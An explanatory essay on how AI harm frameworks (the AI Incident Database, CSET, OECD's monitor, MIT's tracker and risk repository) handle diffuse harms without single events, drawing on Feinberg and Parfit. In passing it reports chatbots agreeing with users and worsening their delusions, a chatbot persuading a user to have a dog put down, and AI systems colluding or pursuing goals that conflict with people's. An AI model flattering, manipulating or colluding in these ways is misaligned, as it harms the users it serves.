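# Classifying diffuse AI harms: how frameworks handle risks that have no single event

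## What makes a harm diffuse

A diffuse harm spreads over many victims, many causes or many years, so no single event contains it. A discrete harm is one an investigator can tie to an event with a date, a place, identifiable victims and a traceable cause. Artificial intelligence (AI) produces both. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian causes a discrete harm, and so does a fraudster who clones an executive's voice to empty a company account. When employers across a country hire fewer beginners each year because software now does entry-level work, the harm is diffuse. It does not happen on any particular day, and most of the people who would have got the jobs never find out.

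Researchers, companies and governments have built databases, catalogues, surveys, risk registers and laws to track how AI affects people. Many of these tools are designed to record events, so they capture discrete harms more easily than diffuse ones, which often have no event to record. How many diffuse harms they include depends a good deal on definitions, so those come first.

In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg uses lawyers' standard account of harm, in which someone harms a person by invading (blocking or thwarting) one of that person's interests. A person has an interest in whatever he stands to gain or lose by, such as his health, his savings or a long project like raising a family. A strong wish is not enough to create an interest, so a football fan with no bet on the match may be disappointed by a defeat but is not harmed by it. Feinberg adds that only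 human beings, alone or in groups and organisations, can invade an interest. An earthquake therefore does enormous harm in the ordinary sense but not in the usual legal one. This restriction makes the account difficult to apply to diffuse harm, because it can be very hard to identify who invaded the interest. A looser definition works better for AI, in which harm is a setback that has already occurred to the interests of a person, group or institution.

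Risk is the possibility of harm, usually described by how likely and how severe the harm would be. A hazard is a source of possible harm. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) recounts a case that involved all of these, the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Engineers had switched off the car's emergency brake, which made it a hazard on public roads, and every mile it drove carried some risk. The crash was the incident, and the death was the harm. When a harm is diffuse, a hazard can create risk and eventually lead to a great deal of harm without any incident.

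A taxonomy is a set of named categories with rules for placing items in them. In *Sociotechnical Harms*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) built one from 172 articles and frameworks. Its five main categories range from demeaning portrayals of social groups to damage to whole social systems. They warn that any taxonomy draws action to some issues over others. Their own definition of harm, "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's operation, does this in a small way. Taken literally, it may not cover an applicant who never learns that a system kept them from getting a job.

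### Four ways to be diffuse

In the simplest case, a harm is diffuse because it falls on many victims and affects each of them only slightly. Suppose a register records only losses of at least $100 per victim. If one person loses $1 million, it records the full amount, but if a million people lose $1 each, it records nothing, even though the total is the same. The results are just as odd for losses close to the minimum. The register records $1 million if 10,000 people lose $100 each but nothing if 10,101 people lose $99 each, although the two totals differ by only one dollar.

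A $100 minimum is reasonable because it avoids processing a million forms about $1 losses. Counting those losses as $1 million may also overstate the harm, since a million people each losing $1 is less bad than one person's ruin, but counting them as zero is wrong too. The result depends largely on whether the minimum applies per person or per event. If one firm overcharged all million customers in a single billing run, a register that added up losses by event would show the full $1 million.

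Small losses can go unaddressed even when no written rule sets a minimum size for harm. Nathalie Smuha's *Beyond the individual* (2021), a study of European law and AI, describes a "threshold problem" in which a person who knows about a harm may still find it too small to be worth challenging. If a million people each make that sensible decision, no case reaches a court.

A harm can also be diffuse in its causes, when many contributors produce it together and none would be enough alone. Smuha finds this at three levels in AI. Components from different makers interact inside one system, many employees shape how one organisation uses it, and many organisations use similar systems at once. Each contributor can then blame the others. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, gives an example from US nuclear testing. Between 1951 and 1962, the government exposed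 about 400,000 servicemen to fallout from the tests, and thousands of them or their survivors later blamed the tests for injuries and deaths. When the paper was written, the courts had awarded benefits to ten men. Claimants had to prove that all the separate exposures that together cause perceptible damage had occurred, and most could not.

A harm can also be diffuse because it builds slowly and has no clear threshold. Suppose a benefits office uses software to decide claims, and each year its staff check 1 percent fewer of the decisions by hand than the year before. An inspector who compares any year with the last one sees almost no change. After thirty years the staff check about 26 percent fewer, but the checking did not fail in any particular year. Smuha points out that delay hides the cause as well as the harm, because by the time anyone notices the damage, the practice behind it is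 old and has mixed with others.

Finally, a harm can be diffuse because no one can say which people a hazard harmed, even when it certainly harmed some. The Cato Institute's *Regulating Environmental Hazards* put the share of Americans who develop cancer in their lifetimes at 30 percent, mostly from natural causes, and noted that no one could tell a cancer due to a pollutant from a natural one. Suppose a pollutant raises that share to 31 percent in a city of a million, purely by adding new cases. It will cause 10,000 of the city's 310,000 cancers, so the chance that it caused any given patient's cancer is one in 31, or about 3 percent. A court that asks whether the pollutant was more likely than not the cause must reject all 310,000 claims. Shrader-Frechette likewise points out that the probability of liver cancer at a given exposure to vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, is known, but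 no one can tell what caused a given tumour.

The uncertainty can also be about who caused the harm. In a Michigan case about the drug diethylstilbestrol (DES), which Shrader-Frechette also describes, the claimants had been harmed, but the court could not link each one to the company that had made her pills. It pooled the claims and charged each manufacturer according to its share of the Michigan market.

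A harm can have some of these features without the others. The billing run had a million victims, but it also had one culprit, one date and a list of the victims' names. A single factory can cause cancer in people whom nobody will ever identify. Harms can therefore be diffuse to different degrees and in different ways, and a framework that handles one kind of diffuseness well may be useless for another.

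### Exhaust fumes and harmless torturers

Philosophers worked on harms with many contributors long before anyone applied the problem to AI. *Rights against Polluters*, by Andrew Kernohan, reports Feinberg's definition of "accumulative harm" as harm to a person from the actions of many people when no single person's action is sufficient to cause it. The standard example is car exhaust, since no one car emits enough to hurt anybody but the emissions of many cars can make the air unhealthy. Kernohan argues that the language of rights works well enough when pollution has one source but fails when it accumulates in public air, so regulators should aim to prevent harm to interests rather than look for violated rights.

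Derek Parfit pushed the problem further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a case he called the Harmless Torturers. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan, 2021) restates it. In the ordinary version, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that gives a different victim a thousand simultaneous electric shocks. Each shock alone is too weak to feel, but a thousand at once are agony. In the "harmless" version, each torturer's button gives one shock to each of the thousand victims. Each victim still gets a thousand shocks and suffers exactly as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

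The main objection to blaming these torturers relies on a principle many people find plausible, that an act cannot be wrong because of its effects on others if no one can perceive those effects. Pain seems to be only as bad as it feels, so if a victim cannot tell 500 shocks from 501, it is hard to see what the 501st torturer did to him. Parfit draws a parallel with drivers in Los Angeles, none of whom, by the same reasoning, does wrong by leaving a broken exhaust purifier unrepaired.

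Parfit's answer to the claim about pain is a reductio, which Shrader-Frechette sets out. A thousand wounded men lie thirsty in a desert. A water cart already holds 100 pints for them, and 900 more people could each add a pint. One extra pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint more, which he can't notice. Now assume two things:

- Pain cannot become imperceptibly better or worse.
- "At least as bad as" is transitive for pains: if A is at least as bad as B, and B at least as bad as C, then A is at least as bad as C.

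The first assumption implies that a man's thirst after two contributions is at least as bad as after one, after three at least as bad as after two, and so on up to 900. Adding the second implies that his thirst with a full pint to drink is at least as bad as with about a tenth of a pint. That is absurd, so one of the assumptions must be false. Parfit rejects the first and concludes that pain can get worse by amounts too small to notice.

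Parfit originally had two explanations of why each Harmless Torturer acts wrongly. One adds up the effects of the single act, which slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims and so causes a great deal of suffering in total. The other appeals to what the torturers do together, whatever each does alone. McMahan reports that the first printing of *Reasons and Persons* recommended the appeal to the group because it was less controversial, while a later printing leaned towards the effects of single acts. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) writes that the appeal to groups is never needed. One of his reasons is a story about a torturer's innocent nephew, who gets to press the button on a holiday when no one else is at work. The machines are already half primed, and the uncle says that lightning did it. It would be odd if the nephew's act were fine when lightning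 primed the machines but wrong when other torturers did, since the victims feel the same either way.

Vance (2025) disagrees with Parfit and takes the case as stated. If no two neighbouring settings of the dial feel different, the harm cannot begin at any setting, because the victim would notice it there. Vance concludes that no single torturer causes any harm, and admits that this answer is odd. Shrader-Frechette agrees with Parfit that such acts matter but thinks his argument for it is poor. She asks what determines the facts that "at least as bad as" is supposed to order if people can be wrong about their own pain. She prefers to ask whether an act raises someone's probability of harm. This test suits the cancer case very well, since the polluter raised everybody's chance from 30 to 31 percent, but it suits the torturers less, because their victims' agony is certain and the puzzle is who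 added to it.

The dispute matters less than it seems for a register of harms, because a list of single acts with noticeable effects stays empty either way, even while a thousand people are in agony. If Parfit is right, each act does a harm too small to enter, and on Vance's view there is nothing to enter. The objection has little force when the loss is money, since someone who loses a dollar is a dollar poorer whether or not they notice. Parfit notes that his argument is less controversial for losses that are merely trivial.

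It matters how small harms are distributed among victims. McMahan imagines a thousand Inflictors who each give a barely perceptible shock to a thousand people, with no victim in common, so that a million people each suffer one faint annoyance. He assumes people can just feel the shocks, to avoid the puzzle about imperceptible pain. Each Inflictor causes as much total pain as each Harmless Torturer, but what she does is plainly less bad. McMahan explains that the torturer contributes to something terrible in each victim's life and the Inflictor doesn't. The same contrast applies to money, and it shows a fault in the $100 minimum that the earlier comparison left out. Here the minimum applies to each separate taking.

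| Who takes what | Total taken | Loss to each victim | Recorded with a $100 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thief takes $1 million from one person | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| A thousand firms each take $1 from a thousand people, with no victim in common | $1 million | $1 | $0 |
| A thousand firms each take $1 from the same thousand people | $1 million | $1,000 | $0 |

The register treats the last two rows alike, even though every victim in one of them lost $1,000. If its keepers added up each victim's losses, they would catch the $1,000 losses but still miss the million people who lost $1 each. On McMahan's view, that is roughly the right priority.

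Parfit thought that people's feelings about diffuse harms go wrong in much the same way as the register. When an act has small effects on very many people, he suggests imagining that the whole effect falls on one person and judging that act instead. He treats blame separately from wrongness. Hurting one person face to face may take more brutality than pressing a button with scattered effects, so the person who presses the button may deserve less blame for an act that is just as wrong.

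### Two distinctions made for AI

Much writing on AI risk divides it into misuse, where people use a system unethically or maliciously, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that this leaves out a third source, which they call structure, where a technology changes people's environment and incentives. Their historical example is the European railway before the First World War. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but on one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to bring on and widen the war.

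Their test is whether better behaviour by one agent, such as a criminal or a careless engineer, would have substantially reduced the risk. If so, the risk is one of misuse or accident. If changing any one agent would leave the risk about the same, it is structural. With an avalanche, for example, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Their AI examples include employers replacing workers because machines have become better value, markets drifting towards monopoly, and privacy eroding as data gets cheaper to collect and sell.

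Structural causes can produce discrete harms, so "structural" does not mean the same thing as "diffuse". In the Uber crash, the car detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had turned the brake off. They felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit, and oversensitive braking would have made the car look bad beside its competitors. The causes were largely structural, but the harm was a single event. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also worry that AI could help one state find another's hidden nuclear missiles, which would tempt both to strike early in a crisis. The resulting war would also have a clear start date.

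Smuha divides harms into individual, collective and societal according to who suffers them. If a biased facial recognition system leads to wrongful discrimination against one person of colour, that is an individual harm. The collective harm is the sum of the harms to everyone the system treats this way. A societal harm damages an interest that society at large holds over and above the sum of individual interests. In this example, everyone has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, including people the system never scans.

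Harm to an interest that everyone holds could perhaps be captured by adding up the harm to each individual, but in practice nobody computes that sum. The law also rarely lets anyone sue over such harm, because a claimant usually has to show an injury of her own. Smuha lists two obstacles besides the threshold problem. People often can't discover that an opaque system harmed them or prove that it did (the "knowledge gap problem"), and they may sign away their protection for some personal benefit while others bear the harm (the "egocentrism problem"). Her remedies come from environmental law: impact assessments before a project starts, ongoing monitoring by a public agency, and rights to get information and bring a legal challenge without showing individual injury. She concedes that damage to the rule of law is harder to measure than damage from an oil spill.

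*Collective Societal Risks*, Heidi Lund's analysis for Sweden's National Board of Trade, finds much the same gap in the European Union's current rules. It says the rules concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, and miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems.

### Diffuse, systemic and catastrophic

Writers on AI often use "diffuse", "systemic" and "catastrophic" for the same worries, though each word describes something different. "Diffuse" describes how a harm is spread over people, causes and time, and "catastrophic" describes how large it is. A systemic risk threatens the working of a whole system, such as a market or a democracy, though the EU's AI Act gives the phrase a narrower legal meaning.

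*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), classifies risks by cause and severity on separate scales. It uses "systemic" for a type of cause, alongside misuse and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not want). Systemic threats emerge from the way AI combines with large social systems, and no single actor intends them. "Catastrophic" refers to a level of severity, which begins when a risk affects roughly 10 percent of the world's population and still allows for recovery. The chapter also divides systemic risks into "decisive" and "accumulative" ones, and lists mass unemployment and the erosion of shared knowledge as accumulative. Under this classification, only some systemic risks are slow.

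A market crash is a clear example of a sudden systemic harm. Suppose automated trading programs react to one another's sales and wipe out a tenth of a stock market's value in an afternoon. The crash damages the market as a whole and has many contributors and victims, but it isn't a catastrophe unless it spreads much further. An investigator can write it up as one incident because it has a known start time and a set of trading records.

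If a million customers each lose a dollar but the payment system keeps working, the harm is diffuse but neither systemic nor catastrophic. A group that used AI to design a pathogen and then released it could cause a catastrophe through misuse. That harm would have a culprit and a release date, even if nobody could trace each infection. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over institutions, would be diffuse and systemic from the start and could become catastrophic.

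The 10 percent line also needs care because it counts the people harmed without measuring how badly each is harmed. A loss of one dollar each for 800 million people would come close to meeting it, and nobody would call that a catastrophe. Grey and Segerie also reproduce a grid by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that avoids this problem. It rates a harm's scope, from one person to almost all future generations, separately from its severity for each person, from imperceptible to crushing. On that grid, the lost dollars rank high for scope and at the bottom for severity.

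## Counting harm by incident: the AI Incident Database and MIT's harm scale

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of events in which AI systems reportedly caused harm or nearly did. It opened in November 2020, and a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now maintains it. It is modeled on aviation, where investigators pool their records of accidents and near-accidents. According to the database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970 partly because of this practice. By the end of July 2026, the editors had reached incident number 1618 (Atherton 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

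For diffuse harms, a great deal depends on what the editors accept as an event.

### From a news story to a record

Anyone can submit a report, which is usually a news story but may be a court filing or a regulator's notice. An editor first checks whether the database already covers the event. If it does, the report joins the existing record, so a later lawsuit or fine over the same event doesn't add to the count. If it doesn't, the editor decides whether to open a new record. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors five questions for this:

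1. Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even if nobody knows the exact model?
3. Did the AI system help to cause the harm?
4. Did anyone or anything suffer harm, or come credibly close to it, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

For the third question, the editor considers whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The AI need not be the only cause. For the fourth, near harm counts only when something outside the system prevented the harm. It is an incident if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

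A report that fails the test may still become an "issue", the database's term for a hazard or concern not tied to a qualifying event, such as a paper showing that a type of model is vulnerable to attack. An ordinary service outage gets no entry, however many people complain, because Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to treat scale as a substitute for harm. Like the $100 minimum in the imaginary register of losses, this rule excludes both trivial complaints and small harms that add up to a large total.

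The AI Incident Database can include slow harms if somebody is clearly responsible for them. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a risk model. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues point out that it is unclear when the faulty algorithm came into use. It is also hard to say when the harm ended, since the accusations left families with severe debts and many children went into foster care. Editors recorded the whole affair as a single incident, number 101, though they could have justified a separate record for every family. The incident count therefore depends partly on how editors group events.

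### Two ways to split a harm

Once a record exists, other researchers can classify it. The most developed scheme for this comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires four elements for an AI harm: (1) an entity that experienced (2) a harm event or harm issue that can be (3) directly linked to the behaviour of (4) an AI system. A driverless metro train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 ran on AI, but the crash was not an AI harm because staff caused it by not setting the brakes after maintenance.

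Hoffmann and Frase first separate tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which generally no one can observe directly. A broken arm and lost income are tangible, while psychological harm, reputational damage and loss of trust are intangible. They then separate harm that occurred (an event) from harm that may occur (an issue). In their example, a self-driving car runs a red light because sunlight interferes with its camera. If the car injures a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss, which they treat as an especially imminent kind of issue. If the junction is empty, it is an ordinary issue, because the same failure could hurt someone later.

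CSET then adapted the scheme to the AI Incident Database, with different rules for tangible and intangible harms. A tangible harm must fall on a specific entity that someone could potentially identify, but for an intangible harm, a description of the affected group is enough. CSET can therefore count some diffuse harms without a list of the people affected, as it does with Google's advertising system, which showed ads for criminal record checks more often on searches for names that suggested a Black person.

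CSET also stopped separating events from issues for intangible harms, because the reports rarely contain enough detail to tell them apart. Even harm in general is often difficult to classify. In CSET's first round of coding, the AI Incident Database shows 41 incidents where AI caused harm, 15 near misses and 44 where it was unclear whether AI caused harm.

The definition of AI also affects which harms are counted. A standard formula for estimating kidney function adjusted its result by race and so understated the risk to Black patients. It was used for decades and probably affected the care of tens of thousands of people. CSET leaves the formula out because it does not classify fixed formulas as AI.

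### Rating severity with a language model

CSET's two annotators per incident could not keep up with a database that grows by hundreds of records a year. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes a tool that gives the job to a large language model. The model works in two steps:

- It reads all the reports on an incident, summarises them, lists the harms and assigns categories of risk from MIT's catalogue of AI risks.
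- In a separate call, it receives only the structured list of harms and rates how severe each one was. Mylius kept the reporters' commentary out of this step because it had led to wrong ratings.

This tool became the MIT AI Incident Tracker. Its original ten categories follow CSET's: physical injury, lost money, property damage, infrastructure damage, environmental damage, toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment, invasions of privacy, harm to people's rights, and harm to democratic norms. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* now has thirteen, adding psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, harm to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Each category has five levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic.

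The MIT group doesn't explain why it added these three. A likely reason for adding psychological harm is that Hoffmann and Frase had already named it as a relevant type missing from CSET's categories. The other two may reflect the spread of synthetic images and video, which can be abusive, deceptive or both, but that is a guess.

The MIT group says its scale rates single incidents and so misses "diffuse harms that build up across many events", such as workers losing their jobs to AI. This limit applies even to the epistemic harm category, which seems suited to slow damage to public knowledge. Adding a category changes how the model describes an incident, but not which incidents it is given.

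Spot-checks in April 2025 suggested that about 20 percent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently coded the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.31, which is usually labelled "fair". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and the weighting makes large disagreements count for more. A score of 0.31 means that the experts' weighted disagreement was 69 percent of what chance would produce.

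The score may understate how much the experts agreed. Most incidents cause only one or two kinds of harm, so most ratings are probably Negligible, and kappa tends to be low when nearly all the ratings are the same. Several language models matched the experts' agreed answers at least as well as the experts had matched each other. This comparison slightly favors the models, because an agreed answer should be less erratic than one expert's first attempt.

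The pilot also covered only ten types of harm, so it left at least some of the current thirteen untested. Mylius found that ratings varied most in the qualitative categories, which depend more on reporters' wording. Hoffmann and Frase's annotators likewise agreed most about deaths and often disagreed about intangible harms. In one incident, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and it is hard to say whether this harmed anybody. Ratings are therefore likely to be least reliable in the categories closest to diffuse harm.

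### A court filing and a slow decline

Atherton and McGregor use as their running example a real emergency motion that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in a bankruptcy case. The motion contained legal errors generated by AI. The table shows how an editor would record it, next to an attempt to enter a much slower, hypothetical change. In the hypothetical, the share of adults in a country who trust most news falls from 50 to 40 percent over ten years, one point a year, and a newspaper reports the trend and blames AI-generated fakes.

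| Field | The court filing | Falling trust in news |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A firm filed a motion with AI-generated errors | None, only a trend |
| Date | The day of filing | None, except the newspaper's publication date |
| Role of AI | Without the AI tool, these errors would probably not exist | Some part of the fall |
| Developer | Unnamed unless a source identifies the tool | Many |
| Deployer | Sullivan & Cromwell; law firms | Thousands of unconnected people |
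| Harmed party | The court and the parties to the case | The public |
| System | AI-assisted legal drafting systems | Many image, video and text generators |
| Result | Incident | Issue |

The filing is easy to enter. As an example of good evidence for a date, Atherton and McGregor give a statement that an erroneous motion was "filed with the Court on April 9, 2026", which appears to refer to this case. Only the developer is missing, and they tell editors not to guess it from the firm's client list.

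Coding the harm is harder, because people who fully agree on what happened can still classify it differently. Under CSET's scheme, it could be a financial loss if someone had to pay lawyers to deal with the errors. On MIT's scale, most of the thirteen ratings would be Negligible. A study of 499 incidents, discussed below, classifies false AI-generated material in court as a harm to human rights and civil liberties.

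The decline in trust fails at the first question because Atherton and McGregor rule that "a general risk, trend, or criticism is not enough". Even if an editor waived that rule, the third question, whether trust would have fallen in much the same way without AI, would also be a problem. If AI fakes caused three of the ten points and other things caused the other seven, the answer is mostly yes. A yes-or-no test can't record a partial cause, so AI's three points would go uncounted along with the other seven.

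The date is just as hard to assign. An editor who can't find an event, a first harm or a lawsuit has to use the day the baseline report came out, so the record would give a single date to ten years of decline.

All three schemes include this harm. The database has an "epistemic integrity" tag for cases where a bounded audience or institution becomes less able to tell what is reliable, CSET lists loss of trust as an intangible harm, and MIT has an epistemic category. But the entry is never classified under any of these because it fails the event test.

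Editors would file the newspaper's story as an issue, but it doesn't fit the short definition of an issue, an alleged harm "that has yet to occur or be detected", because a survey has already detected the decline. Atherton and McGregor's longer description, which includes "recurring concern", fits better, but anyone who counts only incidents will still miss the decline.

The editors have sometimes been more flexible. Incident 348 concerns YouTube, whose recommendation system reportedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether any single viewer was harmed, but say the editors include such cases anyway. Still, the YouTube case involved one system, one company and one election, which makes it much more specific than the decline in trust. The 2026 guide classifies a statistical disparity with no identifiable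 events behind it as an issue rather than an incident.

### A looser definition of an incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a broader definition. Its 2024 wording, which beSpacific reproduces, covers "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. The listed harms include injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A slow loss of trust could in principle qualify as a circumstance in which AI indirectly harms communities.

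The OECD reserves "incident" for events that cause actual harm and uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to harm. Near misses are therefore hazards rather than incidents, as the table shows.

| | Harm occurred | Harm nearly occurred | Harm could occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incident | Incident | Issue |
| CSET (tangible harm) | Harm event | Near miss, a kind of harm issue | Harm issue |
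| OECD | Incident | Hazard | Hazard |

Paeth and colleagues expect "hazard" to become the standard term because people in product safety already use it, and they plan to align the database's "issues" with it. For now, the definitions differ enough that totals from different collections are not comparable.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor finds its incidents in news articles. Software writes a short justification for each label. In practice, the labels cover diffuse harm more readily. The OECD entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025) includes a newspaper article about users whose delusions grew worse as several different chatbots agreed with them. The monitor labelled it an incident because some users had ended up in hospital. It also classed a single fake image as an incident,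 partly for "harm to communities (misinformation)". It classed an article that only warned of possible espionage, deepfakes and cyberattacks as a hazard.

The monitor could probably include the decline in trust, but the label would depend on how the journalist described it. An article that said AI had already damaged trust might be classified as an incident, and one that said AI threatened to do so might be classified as a hazard. If a newspaper covered the survey every year for ten years, one decline might also produce ten entries. A looser definition includes more diffuse harm but makes the count harder to interpret.

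### What incident records are good for

The best argument for counting incidents is that they have happened. A record of who used which system and what went wrong can correct people's assumptions about where the danger lies.

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) collected every generative AI case they could find in the AI Incident Database and a similar archive, 499 in all. They left out the OECD's monitor because it is automated and uses a broader definition. Two of the researchers trained together on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately and settled every disagreement by discussion. For each case, they recorded up to two harms, up to two groups of victims and every failure that contributed.

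Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents, or about 40 percent, and deepfakes accounted for much of this. Invented facts, which people tend to associate with chatbots, contributed to only 56. Most incidents harmed people or groups who had not been using the system, such as the subject of a fake pornographic image. Li and colleagues conclude that developers have little reason to fix the harm unless someone outside makes them, because users get the benefits while other people are harmed.

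An earlier analysis of 639 AI incidents, by Velázquez and colleagues, found the opposite, that most of the harm fell on the person using the system. Li and colleagues attributed the difference to generative AI. That may well be right, but the earlier team used a language model to code the incidents, which could account for some of the gap. Li and colleagues also assumed the worst when a report was vague. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the case as though the decision had been a mistake, so their figures include some harms that may not have happened.

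Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, used more than 200 incidents to work out how harm comes about, then checked the result on another 200 chosen at random. She found three intentional routes (harmful design, misuse and attacks on AI systems) and three unintentional ones (AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", which results from deploying a system in a particular setting). Many cases involved simple systems built for one purpose, and she concludes that the risk of harm correlates only weakly with how capable a model is. This is a reason for regulators to be cautious about using computing power as a proxy for danger, though her sample can't show what more powerful systems will do.

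Incident records also help with accountability. Editors attach the response to each record, whether a fine, refund, apology or recall, so readers can see whether anyone put things right. In the Dutch case, the government resigned. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adds other uses, such as spotting new risks, testing whether safeguards work and pricing insurance.

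Trends in harm are harder to infer from the database. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that it gained 108 records in the three months to January 2026, when deepfake fraud was the largest and most repetitive group. It gained 148 in the three months to July. However, some of the added incidents happened years earlier, and the total depends on how many reports people send in and how fast the editors work. The counts also aren't adjusted for how much people use AI, so if twice as many people use a chatbot and it fails half as often, the number of failures stays the same.

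Press coverage distorts the records further and biases them against harm that builds up quietly. Most records rely on news reports, and in March 2023 more than 99 percent of the reports were in English. Hoffmann expects integration harm to be under-represented because it is less spectacular than misuse. Atherton and McGregor make a similar point about harms that unfold "as ordinary administration".

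Counting incidents can make AI's effect on the environment look smaller than it is. In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, only one incident rated above Negligible for direct environmental damage. Hoffmann lists the consequences of AI's energy use among the harms that rarely appear as individual incidents, along with over-reliance on AI in education and the effects of AI companions on human relationships.

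### Small incidents as symptoms

Defenders of incident counts can reasonably reply that each deepfake of a politician has a date, even if a decline in trust doesn't, and that a growing number of these deepfakes is a warning sign. The database already has ways to handle many similar events. Editors can mark a repeated event as a "variant" of a known incident if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms, and they can record a whole disinformation campaign as one incident.

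Counting harm by incident works when each part of a diffuse harm is serious enough to make the news. Delusions in chatbot users are an example, because each hospital admission is a harm in itself and a handful are enough to justify a proper study.

It works less well when the parts become routine. Suppose people circulate 10,000 political fakes in a year and reporters cover one in 100, which gives the database 100 records. The next year there are 40,000 fakes, but they are no longer newsworthy and reporters cover only one in 500, so the number of records falls to 80 even though the number of fakes has quadrupled. Even an accurate count of fakes would not measure trust, since people may stop believing real videos simply because they know fakes exist.

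Linking an incident to a slower harm also takes much guesswork. Li and colleagues considered systems trained on copyrighted art, where a copyright violation today might be an early sign that human artists' work will lose its value. They did not code such links because they judged them too speculative, and they say that harms that accumulate without a single triggering event are unlikely to appear in these databases.

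Some diffuse harms are made up of events that are each too small to count as incidents. A pupil who lets a chatbot write one essay loses very little, and a reporter wouldn't notice a firm that doesn't advertise a junior post. Each is at most everyday friction, which editors rightly exclude, so a million of them still produce no records. They resemble the button presses of Parfit's Harmless Torturers, which each add an imperceptible amount of pain, though the harm here may take twenty years to appear.

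Incident records are more useful for deciding what to measure than as a substitute for measurement. For example, a run of deepfake cases is a good reason to start an annual survey of trust in the news. The survey would show any decline in trust even after reporters had lost interest in deepfakes, though it would not be enough on its own to determine how much of the decline was due to AI.

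## Choosing how finely to divide risks: the MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public catalogue of AI risks described by researchers, companies and governments. A risk can be included if a published framework names it, even if it involves no specific event, so a slow decline in trust in the news can appear beside a fraud or a crash. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the catalogue holds more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks.

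The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts AI risks into 7 domains and 24 subdomains, but its editors could have used three categories or several hundred. A taxonomy's granularity is how finely it divides its subject. With many narrow categories, people can test for a risk and make someone responsible for it, but they may lose sight of a cause that several categories share. The number of categories can also change how likely people think a risk is.

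### Merging 74 lists into one

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, set out to reconcile lists that often used the same word for different things. Only eight of the 65 documents they had collected by March 2025 defined "risk". They looked for documents that classify AI risks across several industries and places. Their search and experts' suggestions turned up 17,288 articles. The team screened 7,945 of these, using software that learned from their choices to put the most promising articles first, and stopped when relevant ones had become very rare. The first version, in August 2024, included 43 documents. The team copied out all 777 risk categories in them, with quotations and page numbers.

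To sort the risks, they used a method called best-fit framework synthesis:

1. Choose the existing framework that seems to fit the material best.
2. Sort a sample of risks into its categories.
3. Look for common themes among the risks that don't fit.
4. Add, split or reword categories to accommodate them, then repeat with more risks.

The team started the Domain Taxonomy with six areas of risk that Laura Weidinger and colleagues had described for language models in 2022. Many of the first 100 risks concerned security flaws, unreliable systems and failures of governance, which had no obvious place in those six areas, so the team added a seventh domain and several subdomains. After the second 100, it added a subdomain for the welfare of AI systems. After the remaining 577, it split one subdomain in two because it had mixed what AI systems try to do (pursue goals that conflict with people's)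 with what they can do (such as help develop weapons). That made 23 subdomains, the number MIT IDE reported for the 2024 version.

The new 24th subdomain covers multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another. Its main source appears to be the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which describes three ways these interactions go wrong: systems with shared goals fail to cooperate, systems with different goals come into conflict, or systems collude when they shouldn't, for instance in a market. Slattery and colleagues placed that report's risks only in this subdomain.

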